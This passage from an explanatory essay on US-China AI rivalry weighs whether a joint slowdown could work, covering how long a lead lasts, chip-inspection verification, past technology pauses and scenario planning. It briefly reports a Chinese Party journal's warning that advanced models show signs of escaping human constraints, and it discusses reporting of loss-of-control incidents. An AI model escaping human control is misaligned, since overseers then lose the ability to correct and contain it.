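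The competition continued throughout. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

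### What does China want?

Chinese officials have spoken more favourably about international rules than Trump has. In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. Party officials read *Qiushi* to learn which views the leadership approves of, though an essay there does not set policy.

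Some Chinese proposals are also fairly specific. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested that the two countries first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what each report should include, and what should happen if a country failed to report an incident.

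None of this is a request for a slowdown, and some Chinese commentators suspect that American proposals for one are meant to contain China. They have reason to, because American companies have roughly seven times as much computing power as Chinese ones, and a freeze at present levels would preserve their lead. Amodei, the best-known American advocate of pacing, also wants tighter chip controls and, as Willison notes, has warned that authoritarian governments could produce stronger AI than the United States. An official in Beijing could conclude that Amodei wants China to slow down more than he wants the United States to.

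Despite the suspicion, China would benefit from a slowdown if superintelligence is as dangerous as *Qiushi*'s essay suggests, even if China stayed in second place. But Chinese leaders would find it very hard to accept an agreement that kept it there permanently, and they might reasonably ask for more chips in return.

The two governments also disagree about who should make the rules. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson supports talks with Washington but calls for the United Nations to be the main channel. Yicai's *各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026) reports that another spokesperson, asked in November about an AI declaration the United States had signed with nine other countries, objected to closed and exclusive circles.

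### How long could one country slow down alone?

The American fear that slowing down would hand the lead to China can be made more precise. Let L be the leader's advantage in months, and let v be the leader's speed after it slows down, where 1 is its rival's speed. The lead shrinks by 1 − v months every month, so it disappears after

L / (1 − v) months

Recent estimates of the American lead range from about two to nine months. The table shows how long a lead of three or eight months would last.

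| What the leader does | Three-month lead lasts | Eight-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Slows by a quarter | 12 months | 32 months |
| Slows by half | 6 months | 16 months |
| Stops completely | 3 months | 8 months |

The United States could therefore slow down modestly for a year or more without falling behind, if the higher estimates are right. Even then, it could not stop for long. The calculation may exaggerate the danger, because Chinese companies learn partly from American models. If half of their progress depended on American progress, they would slow down too, and each period in the table would double. But if AI begins to speed up its own development, China could catch up much sooner than the table shows.

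### What would a joint slowdown need?

If both countries slowed down together, neither would fall behind the other, but each would have to know that the other was complying. Computing power is the most promising thing to check because advanced models need large numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. The biggest data centres are also visible from space and use as much electricity as a city.

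Seeing a building does not reveal what its chips are doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a snapshot of the model they are working on. Developers would keep records of each training run, and inspectors could check chips at random to see whether the snapshots matched the records. If a secret project uses a share q of a country's chips, and inspectors check n of them, the chance that they find at least one chip from the project is

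1 − (1 − q)^n

Inspectors would need to check about 300 chips to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a project that uses 1 percent of the chips, and about 3,000 for a project that uses 0.1 percent. That is manageable, but the method works only if nobody can tamper with the snapshots and every chip is registered, so it would miss smuggled chips.

Better algorithms make a slowdown harder to enforce every year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project that needs 1 percent of a country's chips today would need an eighth of that in two years, and inspectors would have to check eight times as many chips. AI would also keep improving under a fixed limit on computing power, so negotiators would have to lower the limit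 over time or accept slower progress instead of a halt.

Inspectors would also struggle to detect the automated research that worries the petition's signatories most, because AI systems that design new models can run on the same chips as a customer-service chatbot. Inspectors would need to learn something about the work itself to tell the two apart, and companies and armed forces want to keep that work secret.

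In a trust dilemma, both governments would honour a slowdown once they trusted each other, so verification may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would still be tempted to cheat, so they would also need a penalty for cheating. The most obvious American penalty is to cut off China's chips, but the United States has already restricted them heavily and has less left to withhold. It could instead offer to relax the controls as long as China complied. China could punish American cheating by again restricting exports of metals that chipmakers need.

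China would be more exposed to cheating than the United States. If one country trained AI in secret while the other had stopped, it would gain about a month on its rival for every month it escaped detection. An eight-month lead would give the United States some time to notice. China would start behind and have no such margin, so it may need more intrusive inspections than the United States does before it can feel safe.

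Other countries matter less at first, because American and Chinese companies control about 80 percent of the world's AI computing power. They could become important as algorithms improve, or if companies moved their work abroad to escape the limits.

| What a slowdown needs | In place in late 2026 | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Visible computing power | Few chipmakers, export licences, satellite images | A full register of chips and their users |
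| Verification | National testing of some models, talks on sharing test methods | Foreign inspections and tamper-proof records |
| A response to cheating | Chip controls, limits on metal exports | Agreed penalties, or rewards for complying |
| Other capable states | UN discussions, smaller groups of allies | A common limit or a shared forum with real authority |

A government could begin with the register, which would make smuggling easier to detect even without an agreement. Inspections depend on politics as well as engineering, because even perfect equipment would be of little use if neither country let the other's inspectors in.

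### What do earlier pauses suggest?

In *Paths Untaken* (2022), the AI governance scholar Matthijs Maas looked at past cases of technological restraint and argued that people have held back from promising technologies more often than we tend to think. Such cases are easy to overlook because a technology that nobody built leaves fewer traces than one that changed the world.

This corrects the impression that every useful technology goes ahead, but it does not show how often a deliberate slowdown succeeds, because researchers cannot count all the technologies that somebody tried to stop. Some abandoned projects also ended because they cost too much or did not work, so they are weak evidence of what governments would do with a profitable technology.

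Two temporary pauses are closer to what the petition's signatories have in mind. In July 1974, a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists largely complied until the following February, when they agreed on safety precautions at a conference at Asilomar in California. Most of the work then resumed. But the pause affected relatively few laboratories, little money was at stake yet, and no government thought its survival depended on the results.

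The pause in nuclear testing involved much fiercer rivals. From November 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated a ban. France did not join and tested its first bomb during the pause. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. In 1963 the three original powers agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where others could detect an explosion from a distance. They allowed underground tests, which were harder to detect.

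The nuclear pause shows that rivals can delay work on a powerful weapon even while they distrust each other. It also suggests that a durable agreement about AI would mostly cover what outsiders can observe. For example, a limit on giant data centres would be easier to enforce than one on research methods. But the comparison has an important weakness, because the nuclear powers already had arsenals that could deter an attack, so a few secret tests would not have let one of them disarm the others. If superintelligence could let one side do that, a violation discovered late could leave the other side unable to defend itself.

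### Are safety measures possible without a slower race?

Sceptics can acknowledge what the two governments agreed in 2026 and still think a slowdown is unachievable. Setting up an incident channel, sharing testing methods and keeping weapons under human control would not make either country lose its place in the competition, but slowing down might. A slowdown would also put a great deal of money at risk, since Axios reports that roughly 40 percent of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI.

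Testing before release doesn't necessarily slow the race either. If American companies give the government 30 days to test each new model, the public gets every model a month later, but the companies can train the next one in the meantime, so progress continues at the same rate. On this view, governments can make AI somewhat safer, but rivalry still determines how fast it advances.

Governments and companies can delay AI, at least for weeks. OpenAI stopped its own training after the break-in, and the American government suspended the world's most capable model in the summer, although both believed they were in a race. The United States is also trying to slow China down through chip controls. But governments and companies have yet to show that they can agree with a rival on a longer delay, and after the meetings in Washington and Shenzhen, such an agreement does not seem close.

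Two rival countries might slow AI down by agreeing on safety rules instead of a treaty on speed. Suppose a company takes six months to develop each new generation of models, and both countries require every generation to pass two months of tests before training of the next can begin. A cycle would then take eight months instead of six, and progress would be a quarter slower. Neither government would have to say it had agreed to slow down, but each would still need a way to check that the other was enforcing the rule.

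In his Caixin essay, Abiri says the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would be a natural place to start, but such rules would slow development only if they also covered training, and the American testing plan from August does not cover it.

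## What is left for a government to choose?

A government whose rivals will not slow down with it still has decisions of its own to make. It can start by working out how much pressure it is really under, using five questions that apply to any technology:

1. **How large is the advantage?** What counts is the gain over the best substitute.
2. **How soon does it come?** If the gain is thirty years away, a government can watch others try first.
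3. **Can a substitute or an ally supply it?** Japan has no nuclear weapons but relies on American ones.
4. **Can the country make good a late start?** Meiji Japan defeated Russia 37 years after it set out to learn from the West. Tsarist Russia could not build an electrical industry once war had begun.
5. **Can the country reverse its choice?** Refusing can be as hard to undo as adopting, because engineers who leave a closed industry may not come back.

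| | Closing Germany's reactors | Refusing to edit embryos | Refusing to use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | About 0.3% of output a year | Perhaps 0.4% of output, on optimistic assumptions | Probably large, but hard to measure |
| When it comes | At once | After about 40 years | Within years |
| Substitutes | Coal, gas, renewables, imported power | Testing embryos | None for AI as a whole |
| Late start | Slow, since reactors take years to build | Very slow, since children take two decades to grow up | Fast for chatbots, slow for chips and skills |
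| Reversing the refusal | Harder every year | Easy in law | Easy at first, harder as rivals gain experience |

The pressure is greatest when a large advantage comes soon, nobody else can supply it, and latecomers cannot catch up. Whether a choice can be reversed matters most when a government is unsure if these conditions hold. If a country could easily stop using a technology but could not easily start later, its government should lean towards adopting it. Embryo editing is the opposite case, because a parliament can lift a ban at any time but nobody can undo a change that children have already inherited.

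The Stanford Emerging Technology Review warns that a country may lose the advantages of going first if it moves too slowly, but may provoke a public backlash if it moves too fast, as happened with GM crops in Europe.

### Lead, follow, specialise or rely on an ally

A government that decides it needs a technology can get it in four main ways.

| Strategy | Example | Main cost | States that can use it |
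|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | United States in AI models | Huge spending on an advantage that may fade | A few very large economies |
| Follow quickly | China in AI models | Staying months behind, at considerable expense | States with many engineers and their own computing power |
| Specialise | Netherlands in chip-making machines | Dependence on others for everything else | States with one outstanding industry |
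| Rely on an ally | Ukraine in satellite communications | The supplier can limit or end access | Almost any state with a willing supplier |

Leading in AI is now too expensive for most countries. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about eight times India's five-year budget for its national AI programme. A country that does lead may not stay ahead. According to the Stanford review, export controls can extend an American monopoly for a while but not indefinitely. The review argues that governments often treat delaying rivals as an end in itself and neglect measures that would help them stay ahead, such as letting in more foreign scientists.

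A country that follows the leader avoids some of its dead ends. In October 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking tasks, performed as well on them as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. But a country can copy a model much faster than it can build the computing power to run it for millions of users. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

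The Dutch strength in chip-making machines began with American research. In the 1990s, US national laboratories made breakthroughs in using extreme ultraviolet light to print chips. The Dutch company ASML applied for a licence, and nobody in Washington objected. Its standard extreme ultraviolet machines now cost about $200 million each and the newest about $370 million. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* advises European leaders to give up the "pipe dream of total independence" and build on companies like ASML and Arm, the British firm whose chip designs are in 99 percent of smartphones. These companies give Europe less control than the advice suggests, because ASML's reliance on American technology gives Washington leverage over it and a Japanese group owns most of Arm.

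Relying on someone else's technology is the quickest and cheapest strategy, but the riskiest in a crisis. Ukraine's army has depended on Starlink, an American company's satellite network, for battlefield communications. According to the Stanford review, Starlink's chief executive restricted Ukrainian access several times in ways that affected the country's strategy. Ukraine was still far better off with Starlink, because it had no comparable network of its own.

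Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, argues against such dependence in *The New Bipolar World of AI*. He says sovereignty requires the ability to design, train and run advanced AI systems, not just access to someone else's. Few countries could meet this standard, but a small state can list the services that must never stop, such as hospitals and air defence, and keep a weaker AI system of its own ready for them.

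An alliance could also make dependence safer. Amodei proposes that democracies share chips and chip-making equipment freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries, and he wants the disadvantages of staying outside to be clear. Members would have more secure access to both, though most would still depend on American suppliers. Countries outside the alliance would face more pressure to join, so part of the pressure to adopt AI on the alliance's terms would come from a policy its members had chosen.

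### When does it pay to wait?

The second and fourth questions matter a great deal for AI because it gets cheaper so quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost about 0.04 cents.

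At that rate, a capability that costs 100 now will cost about 8 after one year and 0.6 after two. Waiting one year saves about 92, but waiting a second saves only another 7. If the cost falls by a factor of k each year, a government that has already waited n years can save this much by waiting one more:

saving = (100 / kⁿ) × (1 − 1/k)

It should keep waiting as long as this saving is larger than the harm of another year without the technology.

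Other estimates of the price fall are lower, and the best time to buy depends on which estimate is right. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at five- to tenfold a year. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that the prices companies post for each unit of text their models process fell only about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, after adjusting for the models' quality. Zhu found no clear fall in the price of completing a whole task, but had data on only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest costs, too few to test Epoch AI's estimate.

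| Harm from each year of delay | Cost falls 13-fold a year | Cost falls 5-fold a year | Cost falls 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Wait 2 years | Wait 2 years | Wait 5 years |
| 20 | Wait 1 year | Wait 1 year | Wait 2 years |
| 50 | Wait 1 year | Wait 1 year | Buy now |
| 100 | Buy now | Buy now | Buy now |

When costs fall faster, the best length of time to wait can be shorter, because nearly all the saving comes in the first year of waiting. Waiting also saves the most money when a capability is new. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a new level of performance falls about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later.

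Suppose a tax office could buy a system for reading complicated returns for 100 million euros now or about 8 million in a year, and that a year without it costs 20 million in extra staff time. If the office waits, it will pay about 28 million in all instead of 100 million. Now suppose a system that protects the power grid from hackers also costs 100 million. If there is a 5 percent chance each year of an attack that the system would stop, and an attack would cost 3 billion euros, a year's delay costs 150 million on average. That is more than the price of the system, so the government should buy it now.

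Waiting makes less sense against a rival that keeps improving. The price of a fixed level of performance falls over time, so a government that waits can buy last year's capability cheaply. That is enough for reading tax returns, but an army that has to match its enemy's newest system must pay close to the newest system's price every year.

It also fails if a short lead is decisive. Amodei thinks a country three years behind in powerful AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If he is right, no saving could justify waiting three years. He heads an AI company, so he has an interest in governments buying early, and his comparison depends on AI soon being like a country of geniuses. But a government that thinks he is even fairly likely to be right should treat military AI differently from office software.

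The third danger is that a supplier may stop selling. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of this during the year, and permanently losing access would cost a country 1,000. Waiting then adds an expected loss of 100, more than the 92 it saves. Buying early avoids this loss only if the country can keep what it buys, as it can with an open-weight model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip trailed the best models overall by a year or less.

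The same danger helps explain why Beijing favours its own slower chips. A summary of recent research in *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) describes China as more exposed than the United States to disruptions in chip supply.

The purchase price is also only part of the cost of adopting a technology. A country that waits two years for cheaper AI will still have to prepare to use it, for instance by training staff and reorganising offices. It can avoid much of the resulting delay by running small trials while it waits to buy on a large scale.

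### Railway gauges and the cost of changing course

Waiting has another disadvantage if early decisions settle a technology's form. Path dependence means that early choices become hard to undo, so they keep shaping later ones even after the reasons for them have gone. The distance between a railway's rails is an example.

By 1845 Britain had two main railway gauges. George Stephenson had set his rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, a width he took from coal wagonways in north-east England. Isambard Kingdom Brunel set the Great Western Railway's rails 7 feet apart so that trains could run faster and more steadily, and his trains did better in trials before a royal commission. The commission still recommended Stephenson's gauge, mainly because about 1,900 miles of track already used it, compared with 274 miles for Brunel's. Parliament made it the standard for most new passenger lines in 1846. The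 Great Western kept some broad track until 1892.

Australia's colonies failed to agree on a common railway gauge in time. In the 1850s New South Wales changed its planned gauge after neighbouring Victoria had already ordered equipment for the old one, so passengers between Sydney and Melbourne had to change trains at the border until 1962. Every colony needed railways, but their governments could have chosen a common gauge at little expense before they laid the first track.

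A government becomes less free to choose a technology's form as people buy equipment, learn skills and connect to other users who have made the same choice. It therefore has the most freedom early on, when it knows least about the technology. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. One response is to sign short contracts and insist on equipment that works with several suppliers' products. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the start of a major infrastructure investment is the time to ask whether it will make other options harder to choose later.

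The form of a technology can also have political effects. Langdon Winner argued that nuclear power favours authoritarian politics because reactors need central control and a strong security force, whereas wind and solar power allow communities to run their own supply. France is a democracy with more than fifty reactors, so the effect is not overwhelming. But a country that builds large plants gives up some local control for as long as they run.

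Dafoe believes people often exaggerate path dependence. He thinks a technology usually wins because its costs and benefits are better, and that an early push for a different one would seldom have changed the result. Brunel's railway gauge is evidence against this, since it lost despite performing better. Yet countries can reverse even a large early commitment. In 1886 railway companies in the American South changed more than 11,000 miles of track to nearly the standard gauge in about two days, mostly by moving one rail three inches.

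The model may be the easiest part of AI adoption to change, because companies release better ones every few months. Data centres, national chip industries and the habits of millions of workers will last much longer. A government that wants to keep its options open should therefore worry more about whether its officials could still do their work without a chatbot than about which one they use.

### Planning for eight worlds

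Many of these answers depend on how AI develops, which nobody knows. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the US government, proposed a way to plan for this in a Foreign Affairs essay of January 2026, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether rivals will find breakthroughs easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing to build the most advanced AI. Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds, with a different priority for the United States in each:

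| | China races | China does not race |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, hard to copy | 1. Get there first, perhaps with a new Manhattan Project | 2. Use the lead responsibly and slow down for safety |
| Superintelligence, easy to copy | 3. Keep pace while strengthening defences | 4. Use a brief lead to prepare for others catching up |
| Limited AI, hard to copy | 5. Fund research steadily and spread AI through industry | 6. Concentrate on safety and on sharing the gains |
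| Limited AI, easy to copy | 7. Spread American systems abroad before Chinese ones | 8. Also spread American systems, but with less public money for research |

Sullivan and Feldman want officials to pick the world they think most likely and test each policy against it. Officials should then ask how badly the policy would fail in the other worlds, especially the most dangerous ones, and whether they could reverse it. Intelligence agencies would look for signs that the odds had changed, such as rivals copying new capabilities more quickly.

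Some policies do well in almost every world, because skilled people, reliable energy and good research help a country in all of them. Other policies depend on one or two assumptions. An emergency programme to build superintelligence makes most sense in the first of these worlds and would waste a great deal of money in the last four. Chip controls are most useful when breakthroughs are hard to copy, but in the seventh world they could backfire by slowing the spread of American systems.

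The answers to the three questions depend on each other more than the table suggests. Suppose officials see a 30 percent chance of superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that it would be hard to copy and a 40 percent chance that China is racing. If these are independent, the first world, where all three hold, has a probability of about 7 percent. But Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing overnight if the United States reached superintelligence. If the chance of a Chinese race rises to 80 percent in any world with superintelligence, the first world's probability doubles to about 14 percent. American policy can also change this probability, since a crash programme meant for the first world could help bring that world about.

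Other countries would have to change the questions. China's intentions matter less to Kenya or Chile than whether foreign suppliers will keep selling to them. For a small state, the third question could be whether its access to foreign models is secure. If it is, the state can save money by renting them in most of the worlds. If not, it should pay for local computers and open models, even though they would look wasteful if nobody ever cut off its access.

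### Does "others will do it anyway" excuse a state?

Governments sometimes defend a harmful choice by saying that another country would have made it anyway. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this reasoning in 1975 and called it the argument from no difference. According to this argument, a state does nothing wrong by taking part if the outcome would be the same whatever it did.

The facts are rarely so certain. Suppose rivals are 90 percent likely to build a weapon that would kill a million people. A state that builds it first raises the chance to 100 percent, adding 100,000 expected deaths. It may also bring the weapon forward by several years, or persuade others that holding back is hopeless. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* uses the example of a party that always loses elections to explain Glover's point about such spirals. One supporter's vote will not change the result,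 but it may help stop other supporters from giving up. Talk of an AI race can likewise discourage governments from holding back.

Sometimes one participant makes no difference. Kagan (2011) describes cases in which the result is bad if enough people act, yet no individual's act seems to change it. Glover imagined a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every villager's plate. No bandit now does any villager noticeable harm, but the villagers go just as hungry, so an argument that clears every bandit of blame must be mistaken.

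The opposite view is that a person must refuse to take part in a wrong even when it will happen anyway. The legal philosopher John Gardner found this puzzling, because it is hard to see how anyone can share in a wrong without making some difference to it. And if a state refuses a weapon on these grounds and its neighbour then invades, the citizens who suffer may have had no say in the refusal.

A government that says "better us than them" is instead claiming that it will make a difference, because it would use the technology more responsibly than its rival. This can be a good reason to adopt the technology, but the government then has to behave better in practice, for example by accepting inspections or limits on how its police use it.

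Pressure from rivals can excuse only what it forces a state to do. For example, fear of falling behind in genomics cannot justify taking people's DNA without their consent, since Britain kept up using DNA from volunteers.

A state may also owe something to the people it harms, even if it had no better choice. Rendall (2015), in *Carbon leakage and the argument from no difference*, considers the claim by rich countries that others would burn the fossil fuels if they did not. He argues that even if this is true and justifies their emissions, these countries still profit at the expense of the victims of climate change and ought to compensate them. The same reasoning can apply to a weapons programme. The United States tested nuclear weapons in Nevada because it feared falling behind the Soviet Union. In 1990 Congress agreed to pay $50,000 each to people who had lived downwind of the tests and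 later developed certain cancers.
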